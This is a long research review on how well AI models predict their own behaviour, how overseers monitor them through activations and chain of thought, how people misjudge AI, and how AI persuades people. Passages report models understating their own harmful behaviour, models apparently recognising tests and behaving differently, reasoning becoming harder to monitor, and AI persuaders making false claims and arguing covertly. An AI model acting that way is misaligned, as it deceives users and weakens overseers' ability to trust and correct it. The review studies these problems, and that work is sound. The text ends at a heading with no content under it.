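Someone deciding whether to trust an AI system usually wants to know how often it will lie, give in to pressure or break a rule. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can predict such behaviour in themselves. Its nine behavioural evaluations covered demographic bias, giving in to users, ability in different subjects, cheating on tasks, misuse, lying under pressure and misbehaviour by agents. The twelve model entries came from six companies. Six were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without reasoning.

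Each evaluation measured how often a model showed a particular behavior under different conditions. One measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, with academic subjects as the conditions. The table gives the average correlations between the measured rates and various predictions.

| What the predictor had | Whose prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model's, about itself | 0.04 |
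| A description of the situation | The model's, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's record in other conditions | The model's, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's record in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4's, about the model | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model's, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model's, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models', about themselves | 0.35 |
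| Other models' measured behaviour | The average of that behaviour | 0.53 |

Models could predict almost nothing about their own behavior from a description alone. They did better with more information, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" worked at least as well as asking about themselves. The difference between the two results, 0.28 and 0.24, is small enough to be chance.

The figure of 0.35 for other models' answers comes from averaging several predictions, which cancels out some of their random errors and makes self-knowledge look worse than it is. In Blandfort and Pawar's fairer comparison between single models, each model's answers correlated 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with another model's, an advantage of 0.02 for self-prediction.

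The noise ceiling is below 1 because the measured rates contain random error. If a model gives in 30% of the time on history questions and 35% of the time on law, a test with 20 questions on each could easily put the two in the wrong order. The researchers estimated the ceiling by simulating such errors, and left out cases where behaviour was too noisy or too constant to rank. Models that saw the exact questions typically reached 27% of the ceiling when predicting themselves, while the average behaviour of other models, used as a prediction, reached 69%.

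Other models' behaviour is a good guide only where models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of a model's reliable variation was its own as

1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between its behaviour and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the model's own share is about 56%. The estimate was about 4% on the test of ability, since most models find the same subjects hard, and up to 97% on tests of whether agents follow a company's policy. A model that knew itself would therefore have had little chance to show it on the first test and a good chance on the others.

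Models also showed little self-knowledge where they behaved differently from one another. On one of the policy tests, other models' average behaviour was useless as a guide to a given model's behaviour (−0.09), but the model's predictions about itself reached only 0.11. These predictions were difficult because the model saw only the start of a long interaction. In the test of demographic bias, models differed a lot and each saw everything, but their predictions about themselves and about AI agents in general both reached 0.26.

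However, after accounting for other models' average behaviour, a model's predictions from the exact questions still had a small correlation (0.12) with its own behaviour. This could be self-knowledge, or it could come from reading the questions well in ways that the other models' average did not capture.

A correlation also doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low overall. A model that predicts rates of 2%, 4% and 6% gets a perfect correlation if the real rates are 20%, 40% and 60%. Blandfort and Pawar measured bias separately and found that it favoured the model making the prediction. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates for themselves 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. When they were given the exact questions, the gap was 9 points. On the test of ability, where a high rate is good, naming the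 model raised its prediction. The researchers planned this comparison only after seeing the results, but it fits a finding from a planned analysis that models understate their harmful behaviour. For example, Llama 3.3 70B predicted it would give in to an objecting user 0% of the time in every subject.

The three frontier models did not clearly predict their own behaviour better than the smaller ones did. When they had only a description, their correlation was 0.02 higher, with a margin of error from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. The comparison covered only four of the nine tests, because some frontier models' behaviour hardly varied on the agent tests. They may have behaved well there because they recognised that they were being tested. Where frontier models did predict better, they predicted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own, so their advantage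 seems to come from a better understanding of AI assistants in general rather than of themselves.

### Why training on one's own record is difficult

A developer could try to improve a model's self-predictions by fine-tuning it on measurements of its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models and found that the training also changed how the models behaved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives in to users 30% of the time and learns to say so, but the training lowers the real rate to 20%, so the model's answer is accurate only for its behaviour before training. Training it to say 20% could change the rate again. The description becomes accurate only if the process reaches a fixed point, where learning the description no longer changes the behaviour.

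Binder's team had also noticed a small change of this kind, so they tested each model's predictions against its behaviour after training. Their models could still learn to predict short answers, whereas what Blandfort and Pawar's models learned did not carry over to other behaviours, or from rates to single prompts. Blandfort and Pawar suggest this is because a model about to write "Fuji" already has that word in some form in its internal activity, and training can teach it to report a property of the word. By contrast, its rate of giving in across hundreds of conversations is not present in any one computation, so they suggest the model can only memorise the number.

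Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, found that models also have difficulty predicting their own abilities. They asked models that process images to predict their performance on 11 kinds of visual task. GLM-4.6V-Flash predicted about 80% on questions about spatial relations and 82% on visual mathematics, but scored 88% and 52%. Across 26 open models, the predictions identified the harder of two kinds of task in only 52% of cases, barely better than guessing. The average scores of other models identified it in 94%. More accurate models were no better at predicting their own weaknesses than less accurate ones.

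Training again helped only partly. Models that learned from their past scores could estimate their overall accuracy on new kinds of task, but still could not predict which kinds would be hard. Once models had answered five questions of each kind, Kim and Moon found that the probabilities the models gave their own answers revealed weaknesses that other models did not share. The confidence the models stated in words revealed little about these weaknesses.

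### Are capable systems easier to predict?

A more capable model might be harder to predict because it has more options, or easier because it is more consistent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how far a single belief can account for a model's decisions. They used nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in three settings: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, judging whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result. Each setting had 500 cases, and each model gave 16 responses per case, including probabilities, decisions and bets.

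Suppose a model assigns a 40% chance to a player being the werewolf. If it has been told to act when the chance is above one third, it should act. It should also accept a bet that wins two points if the player is the werewolf and loses one point otherwise, because the average gain is 0.2 points. A modeller who knows the 40% can predict both choices if the model is consistent.

The researchers wrote the probability of each yes-or-no decision as

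logit P(yes) = a + b × logit(z)

where z is the model's belief, a number from 0 to 1, and logit(z) is the logarithm of z / (1 − z). The constants a and b describe where the model's threshold lies and how sharply it switches. They estimated z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put two responses in the right order about 80–95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. They also tended to demand a higher probability before accepting a bet than before taking an equivalent decision described in other words, an inconsistency that had largely disappeared in the strongest model.

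Predictions for the most capable models stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the equation on two settings and tested it on the third, or tested it on a new way of describing the decision. These predictions were much worse for weaker models. For the best models, the answer to one question about how likely the event was had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined.

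Assuming rational choice, which misleads AI models about people, may therefore work fairly well when the target is a capable AI model. But even if a target acts consistently on its beliefs, the modeller needs to know those beliefs to predict it. Smolin and Wilder found that a model can reach different beliefs about the same case depending on how its reasoning happens to go. In the two models they checked, the reasoning text accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities given for a single case. The tasks were also single decisions in which the models had no obvious reason to hide what they believed.

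This is more consistent with Blandfort and Pawar's results than it first appears. A capable model's statements about the world, such as the chance that a player is the werewolf, are a good guide to what it will do next, but its statements about its own behavior are a poor one because they require the model to have a theory of itself. An overseer may therefore learn more by asking a model to assess a situation than by asking how it would behave.

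### Predicting unfamiliar agents

A company whose AI agent negotiates with another company's agent usually can't see the other agent's instructions or ask it what it believes. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well a modeller could predict such an agent's decisions after seeing it play between 0 and 16 games. Teams at a university hackathon had built the 91 target agents to bargain over money or the price of a good. All the agents ran on versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash but had different instructions and rules.

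One way to predict the agents' decisions was to show Gemini 2.5 Flash the earlier games and ask what the agent would do next. If resemblance were enough for accurate prediction, this should have worked well, because many of the agents ran on the same model or a close relative. The other way was to use a statistical program for tables of data, which learned from the earlier games and from thousands of decisions by 13 other AI agents. Shapira and colleagues also gave this program the activations of a small language model that had processed the negotiation, but they did not use the small model's own predictions.

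The statistical program predicted which offers would be accepted better than Gemini did. Scores give the chance of rating a randomly chosen accepted offer above a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing scores 50%. In bargaining, the program's score rose from about 67% with no earlier games to 83% with 16, compared with about 77% for Gemini with 16. In price negotiations with no earlier games, Gemini did no better than chance, while the program scored 74–81%, depending on which small model it used. Gemini's predictions of the size of the next offer in bargaining were less accurate than always guessing the average.

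The program had an advantage in this comparison because it had data from other agents that Gemini never saw. The result still shows that sharing a base model with the target does not replace evidence about how agents behave. It also shows that a small model's activations can contain useful information missing from its answers, since removing the activations from the program lowered its bargaining score from 83% to 79%.

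Resemblance is more useful when the modeller needs to predict a target's mistakes. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) studied questions about documents that give ordinary words special meanings. A contract might define "Trademarks" as only the names on an attached list, so a distributor wouldn't have to report the misuse of a similar name. A model that hasn't seen the definition will probably get this wrong. DeepSeek V4 Flash made this kind of error on 44% of the questions about redefined common words, and often repeated the same wrong answer when asked again.

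The researchers gave a small model, Qwen2.5, the answers but not the definitions, and used the probabilities it assigned to each option to rank the questions by how likely DeepSeek was to fail. The version with 7 billion parameters had an 85% chance of ranking a question that DeepSeek got wrong above one it got right. The chance was 70% for the version with half a billion parameters and 87% for the one with 14 billion. It was only about 62% when the ranking used DeepSeek's own stated confidence, but DeepSeek did not have the answers.

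A small model can do this because models from different companies fail on many of the same questions. DeepSeek missed 78% of the invented-vocabulary questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were unrelated. The method is therefore a kind of simulation that uses one model's difficulty with a question to predict another's. It requires knowing the right answers in advance. Without them, the 7-billion-parameter model's uncertainty was almost useless for finding errors on redefined words (54%).

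### Reading internal activity

Researchers who have access to a model's internal activity don't have to rely on its answers. Overseers can also often follow what a model is doing by reading its chain of thought. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the AI company Anthropic considers studying internal activity increasingly urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

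A probe can check activations only for something the researcher has thought of in advance, such as whether a story character's belief is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that translates activations into ordinary sentences. The method starts with two copies of the target model. The first copy receives a list of activations and describes it in words. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The translator is as similar to its target as possible, but it reads the target's activations instead of predicting what the target would do.

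Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Questions about behaviour could easily have missed this, because a model that recognises a test may act differently outside it. In a separate exercise, AI agents investigating a model that researchers had trained to misbehave did better with these translations than without them.

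A fluent translation can still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even understandable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, as agents did with colour hints in the card game Hanabi. Standard benchmarks for such translations may not catch this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites evidence that a system can pass them without access to the target's activations, presumably because the text alone often reveals the answer. Fraser-Taliente's team therefore checked important findings in other ways, such as changing the prompt to see whether the model's behaviour changed as the translation implied.

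Anthropic is also developing simpler tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe one in preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*. It lists the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation, and their improved version more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning.

According to Lindsey, translating a model's activity into text has proved more practical than fully explaining its mechanisms, and Anthropic already runs some monitors based on such tools. But the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its main protection against misbehaviour.

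## How people misjudge AI by treating it as human

Most people who use an AI system can't examine its internal activity, so they judge it by what it writes, which reads as if a person had written it. Capraro (2026) points out in *LLMorphism* that for most of history only people could produce fluent, responsive language, so treating such language as a sign of a mind was a sensible habit. The habit is hard to break. In the 1960s, users credited ELIZA, a chatbot that did little more than match patterns in their sentences, with understanding and empathy.

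The same habit affects what people use a language model for. Someone who has watched a colleague solve a difficult equation will trust that colleague to add up a bill, but a language model that can solve the equation may still add up the bill incorrectly.

### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this kind of inference the human generalisation function. It takes a question and a model's answer, and gives a person's belief about whether the model will answer another question correctly.

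To measure it, they asked people online how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each person how a model had done on a different question and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including chemistry, law and logic puzzles. In a trial run, most random pairs of questions led nobody to revise their estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would. They collected 18,972 examples.

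People changed their minds about a model's other abilities more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. If a model failed a basic question about colour, for instance, they were likely to lose confidence in its ability to do chemistry, but a correct answer made little difference. This is a good way to judge humans, because almost anyone who can do advanced chemistry can also name a colour.

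Using one correct answer to predict whether another will be correct works less well for language models than for people. Llama 2 70B kept track of which player was in which position in a story about a football match, then failed a nearly identical problem. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy correctly but couldn't tell which of two people had done something clearly wrong. In both cases, seeing the first answer had made people more confident that the model would get the second question right.

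A smaller experiment compared how well people predict models with how well they predict other people. Participants knew that some answers came from humans and some from AI, but not which. Their predictions were more accurate for humans, both when they were confident that the next answer would be right and when they expected a mistake. Participants couldn't have treated the two groups differently, so the same way of generalising must have suited humans better. The experiment covered only two kinds of question, and just 15 people supplied the human answers.

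Some errors came from treating the model as a conventional computer rather than as a person. One survey participant wrote, "This question is just math, it should know". The assumption that computers are good at math is also unreliable for language models.

### Why a better model can mislead more

Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a stronger one can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who tries both might use the weaker model only for arithmetic and trust the stronger one with all three. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the stronger model will get two thirds of the user's questions right, while the weaker one will get all of its questions right, even though the stronger model can do everything the weaker one can.

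Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by scoring people's expectations. For a single question, the score is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will answer correctly, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Someone with these priorities should use the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α). With α at 1 the threshold is 50%, and with α at 99 it is 99%. The researchers averaged the scores over 500 pairs of questions and divided by the highest total possible for that model. The table shows four of the eight models they tested.

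| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at the 50% and 90% thresholds and the worst at 99%. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. On those questions, people would on average have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of being right, so GPT-4's failures were only very slightly harder to anticipate than Alpaca's.

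This score doesn't reflect how many mistakes a model makes. GPT-4 made fewer than Alpaca, so a person who trusted both equally would still have run into fewer errors with GPT-4. The comparison also used BERT's estimates of what people would believe about these models, rather than people's own answers. The result supports the claim that greater capability doesn't make a model's failures easier to foresee. It is weaker evidence that people would be safer with the less capable model.

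### Easy for people

Vafa's models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones fail far less often. But they still make mistakes where people don't expect them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. For one question, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. For another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

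The questions come in 136 families of four closely related versions. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Under the stricter measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four versions correctly on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The same five models passed 85.8% of families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra passed the most, at 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%.

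The models' mistakes were concentrated in certain families. If a model had a 3% chance of error on every try, regardless of the question, it would get all 16 answers right for only about 61% of families, and the actual figure is much higher. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture. A user who knew this could predict the failures fairly well, but would have to learn it from experience with models. People see so easily that they would hardly think of sight as a skill a brilliant mathematician might lack.

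Language models make the reverse mistake of treating people as if they were models. More advanced models, for example, underestimated how hard students would find exam questions. How easy a task is depends on the mind doing it, much as Yudkowsky argued about what is "easy to understand".

People may also overestimate one another on these questions. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models. Since people are no more accurate overall, the models' errors seem strange because of which questions they get wrong.

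The exam can't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries and reviewers agreed that a leading model's failure would look absurd. The exam does show that the uneven pattern of ability that misled people in 2024 still exists. But Kelly and colleagues did not ask people to predict the models' answers, as Vafa and colleagues had, so the exam doesn't show how many people the pattern still misleads.

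### Expecting a perfect reasoner

People don't always expect AI to behave like a person. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, 72 students played a game in which the player whose guess was closest to two-thirds of the average won £3. Each student played against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude.

The students guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the chatbots. Half of them went lower against the chatbots, by 18 points on average. The number who guessed 0, which is the right answer only if everyone reasons perfectly, rose from 3 to 11. Six of those 11 said the chatbots would be able to reason their way to 0. Four others expected the chatbots to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone could share the prize. That expectation is odd, because the prize is £3 however many people share it.

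Part of the drop may have come from practice, since every student had already played several versions of the game against people. In three of the four sessions, students had played other versions before the relevant game against people, and there the average fell by only 4.1 points, which could be chance (p = 0.153). The rise in guesses of 0 was more robust, though still only marginally significant in those sessions (p = 0.066).

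The students who guessed 0 badly misjudged their opponents, because both chatbots had guessed 50. They still won, since any guess below 50 beats two players at 50, so winning gave them no reason to doubt what they believed about the chatbots. They could learn the chatbots' guesses only at the end of the experiment.

Students who had solved a simpler two-player version were more likely to guess 0 against the chatbots, though this difference could be due to chance. They may have been projecting, by assuming that the chatbots would reason as far as they themselves did. Other students may have relied on the common idea that computers are logical. That idea fits newer models better, since many of those in Kim's study usually guessed 0 against other AI. The same belief about AI can therefore become more or less accurate within a year or two as models change.

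### When it helps to describe AI as a mind

Treating a model as if it had beliefs and goals can still be the best way to predict it. Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance: you work out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation, and expect it to act rationally on those beliefs and desires. For example, someone playing against a chess program who notices that their queen is undefended will expect the program to take it. They don't need to know how the program works or whether it really wants anything. In Dennett's view, describing the program this way is justified if it leads to good predictions.

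Treating AI as human predicts some of its behaviour well. Smolin and Wilder could predict decisions from a single estimated belief much better for the most capable models than for weaker ones, so explaining decisions by beliefs, as people do with each other, may work better as models improve.

The intentional stance works less well when a belief that would guide a person in many situations guides the model in only one. The models in SimpleToM said that Mary didn't know about the mouldy chips, then often predicted that she would report them. We would confidently expect a person who gave the first answer to get the second one right. The stance can fail here for the same reason that people misjudged Llama 2, which is that we assume a system can use what it shows in one answer when it gives the next.

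Murray Shanahan, a researcher who has written about the nature of language models, instead describes a chatbot as playing a role. Its training enables it to continue a text as many characters would, and its developers have steered it towards one of them, a helpful assistant. In this description, words like "believes" and "wants" apply to the character. Suppose a chatbot playing a careful financial adviser recommends the certain $5 over the gamble for $10. A user who attributes that caution to the model rather than the adviser will be surprised when the same model, asked to play a gambler, chooses the gamble.

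The role also doesn't determine everything the model does. GPT-5 did about as well as usual on medical questions even when playing a weak student. A model playing an expert doctor may still miscount the mugs in a picture. Knowing the character helps predict what a model will try to say, but predicting whether it will succeed requires knowing about the system playing it.

Shanahan and Dennett conflict less than it might appear. Dennett's approach will predict well when applied to the character the model is playing, as long as the model stays in that role. Shanahan's role-play description adds a warning that the character's beliefs and wishes may disappear when the role changes. Capraro cites Shanahan's related warning that conversation with a language model can create the illusion of a thinking creature.

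### Denying an ability because it isn't human

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe the opposite mistake, which they call anthropocentric bias. One form is denying that a system has an ability because it doesn't do the task the way a human would. For example, a critic might say that a program isn't really good at chess because it searches through millions of positions. This resembles the anthropodenial that de Waal saw in people's judgements of apes. But apes and humans probably share the underlying process, whereas a machine may have a real ability that works quite differently.

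The same problem arises with theory of mind. If a model reliably predicted what people would do in new situations, its lack of a body or feelings wouldn't be enough reason to dismiss that ability. Alon and colleagues ask whether an AI could gain the benefits of theory of mind without the pressures that shaped it in people, such as the need for trust and the risk of being cast out of a group. They consider the question unsettled, but suggest that AI needn't copy human social intelligence to be useful.

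Some apparent AI failures reflect anthropocentric bias, but others are real limitations. A process unlike a human one can work just as well in the situations researchers have tested and still fail in others. For example, Maia predicts people's chess moves without calculating ahead, but that doesn't suggest it could predict how they will vote. A fair test would vary the situation and check whether the ability holds up. Psychologists try to settle similar disputes about apes in the same way.

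People can both overestimate and underestimate a model by assuming that the tasks hardest for humans are also hardest for AI. They would be sure that a model that proves a hard theorem can count mugs, and they would doubt that a model that can't count mugs had proved the theorem. Both conclusions would usually be right about a person. Capraro describes another version of the mistake, in which people see that language models write like humans and conclude that humans think like language models. He offers this as a hypothesis and has no data yet on how common it is.

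### Can AI predict what people expect of it?

People's mistakes about AI show that intelligence and a shared language aren't enough to model a different kind of mind accurately, but it doesn't follow that AI systems must be equally wrong about people. Vafa's participants saw only one answer from a model before they judged it and never found out whether their predictions were right, whereas a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Rambachan suggests in MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) that people may also improve as they gain experience with models.

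Vafa's team also ran a more direct test, in which language models predicted when a person would change their mind. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT had an 81% chance of telling them apart. GPT-4 had a 64% chance, which was worse than a simple formula (69%) that used only whether the first answer was right and whether both questions came from the same task.

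In Vafa and colleagues' comparison of BERT and GPT-4, the amount of evidence about people probably mattered more than the size of the model. BERT had trained on 18,480 examples, while GPT-4 had seen only ten. When they trained two versions of Llama 2 on the same examples as BERT, the larger version did slightly better than the smaller one (79% against 76%). The comparison between BERT and GPT-4 therefore doesn't establish their suggestion that larger models lose some of the information needed to predict people.

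Even a small model can therefore learn a good deal about how people generalise, including where they go wrong. A developer could use such a model to warn users before they give an AI system a task it is likely to fail, and to identify the mistakes users are least likely to check for.

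## Whether persuasion and manipulation need an accurate model

An AI system might not need an accurate model of a person to manipulate them. A swindler can succeed with flattery and a deadline while knowing very little about the victim. Still, a system that can predict people's mistakes could help someone exploit them, and researchers worry that a capable system might understand a person well enough to talk them into almost anything.

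Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses their judgement by deceiving them, as Simon (2026) explains in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. An AI system could do either by using an accurate model of the individual to choose whatever will move that person, or by using methods that work on most people, such as giving many relevant facts, writing fluently and persisting.

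Suppose 100 voters are undecided about a new railway, and 60 care only about its cost while 40 care only about its noise. A persuader who knows these numbers but can't tell the voters apart, and has time to give each voter only one argument, will talk about cost and win over 60. A persuader who knows what each voter cares about will pick the right argument for each and win over all 100. But a persuader with time to give every voter both arguments will also win over all 100, without knowing which issue each one cares about. Knowing the individual matters most when time is short, or when an argument that suits one person puts another off.

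### What personal information adds

Researchers can test whether knowing about an individual helps a model persuade them by giving it personal information about some people and not others. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant. Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating*, which covers the version published in 2025, lists these facts as age, sex, ethnicity, employment and political affiliation.

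With this information, GPT-4 had 81.7% higher odds than human opponents of increasing the participant's agreement with its side. If people succeeded in 30% of debates, for example, GPT-4 would succeed in about 44%. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage over people was smaller and could have been due to chance (p = 0.31).

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that personal information hardly affected persuasion. It had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Some models received the person's initial opinion and their explanation of it. Others were trained on data that also included nine facts about each person's background and politics. The table shows how much further several changes moved opinions, in points on a 100-point agreement scale.

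| Change | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, commercial models | 0.63 |

No way of using personal information added more than one point. More computing power increased persuasiveness when every model had the same post-training, but size and persuasiveness were not reliably linked among commercial models. Two versions of GPT-4o with similar sizes but different post-training differed by 3.5 points.

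The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Salvi's 81.7% compares GPT-4 with human opponents, not with GPT-4 lacking the information. GPT-4 differed significantly from human opponents only when it had the information, but showing that the information made the difference requires comparing the two GPT-4 groups directly, and each contained only some of the 820 people. Hackenburg and colleagues made the direct comparison with far more people. The studies also measured different outcomes. Many small shifts in the intended direction could greatly raise the odds of a success while barely moving the average opinion. Personal information may also have added less in the later study because its models were already supplying plenty of facts.

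Argyle and colleagues (2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not much more persuasive than a single generic one. In what appears to be the same experiment, all versions contained the same facts and claims and differed only in presentation, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026). The AI therefore couldn't give different people different arguments, which is what would help with the railway voters.

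None of these experiments tested a persuader with an accurate model of each person. Someone's age and party are weak evidence about which argument will persuade them, and a chatbot without such details can still learn from what the person writes. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that personalisation gives a persuader more options, and suggests asking which kind helps most, and by how much, rather than whether any does.

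The reply-selection method in the table also depended on a model of people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the reader's mind. At each turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. The trained GPT-4o is a forward model, but mostly of how people in general react.

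Such a model seems to have done more than select replies with more facts. Across the different instructions, each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Reply selection added only 1.15 claims per conversation for open models, which at that rate would explain about a third of a point of the 2.32-point gain. This rough calculation suggests that much of the gain came from choosing replies that were better in other ways. Predicting people's reactions therefore helped, even though knowing who they were added little.

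### More facts than a person can type

By 2026, AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate test, people who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than people who had talked to a canvasser.

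The AI systems may have won by writing more and replying faster rather than by understanding people better. They averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

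Limiting the AI's messages also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. This fits the railway example, since a persuader who makes 37 claims is more likely to make one that matters to the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues also consider two other explanations: each claim may add a little to the persuasive effect, or people may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

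The number of claims only partly explains persuasiveness. After their coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims, or 1.6 more per conversation, which implies a total of between four and five. So they were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI while making fewer than half as many claims. They may have chosen arguments that suited the listener better, or extra claims may matter less after the first few. After accounting for the number of claims, human persuaders did 1.4 points better than AI across all the conditions, though this could be chance (p = 0.07).

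All the AI systems in the political conversations were told to persuade by giving information, so the study can't show how well they would have done by trying to understand each person. Most of the human persuaders tried something like this, relying mainly on stories, questions or the other person's values. They were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts, but the persuaders all chose their own approaches and might have done worse with different ones.

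A persuader with no insight into people can still mislead them by making many factual claims. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. In the 2025 study, telling a newer version of GPT-4o to use information lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. But when the researchers told a Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

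Facts may also be better at changing opinions than at prompting action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to act. In the charity test, Claude Opus 4.6 therefore focused on what a donation would achieve.

People may also be more open to persuasion simply because they think they are talking to a machine, which would help a chatbot persuade them even if it knew nothing about them. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person. Those who believed they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more,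 apparently because they thought an AI couldn't be persuaded.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) divided 3,160 people into three groups to test persuasion in everyday chatbot use. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

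Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The 21 points can't be compared directly with the roughly 13 points by which AI moved opinions in Hackenburg's 2026 experiments. Those experiments measured strength of agreement, and a small change in strength can move many people from no to yes.

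Over eight weeks of conversation, the covert chatbot had far more opportunity to learn about a user than a chatbot given a list of personal details. It should have done better if familiarity were enough to change minds. But the experiment didn't vary familiarity alone, because the covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, while the open conversation was entirely about it. The result suggests that attention and the amount of argument matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that an accurate model of the user would be useless.

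Velez and colleagues conclude that most experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence so far that AI's success in experiments has carried over to the real world. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg's team followed up five to ten months later, AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. Lasting influence would require people to keep coming back, and a model of what holds a particular person's attention might help more with that than with winning a single argument.

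### When the persuader has to ask

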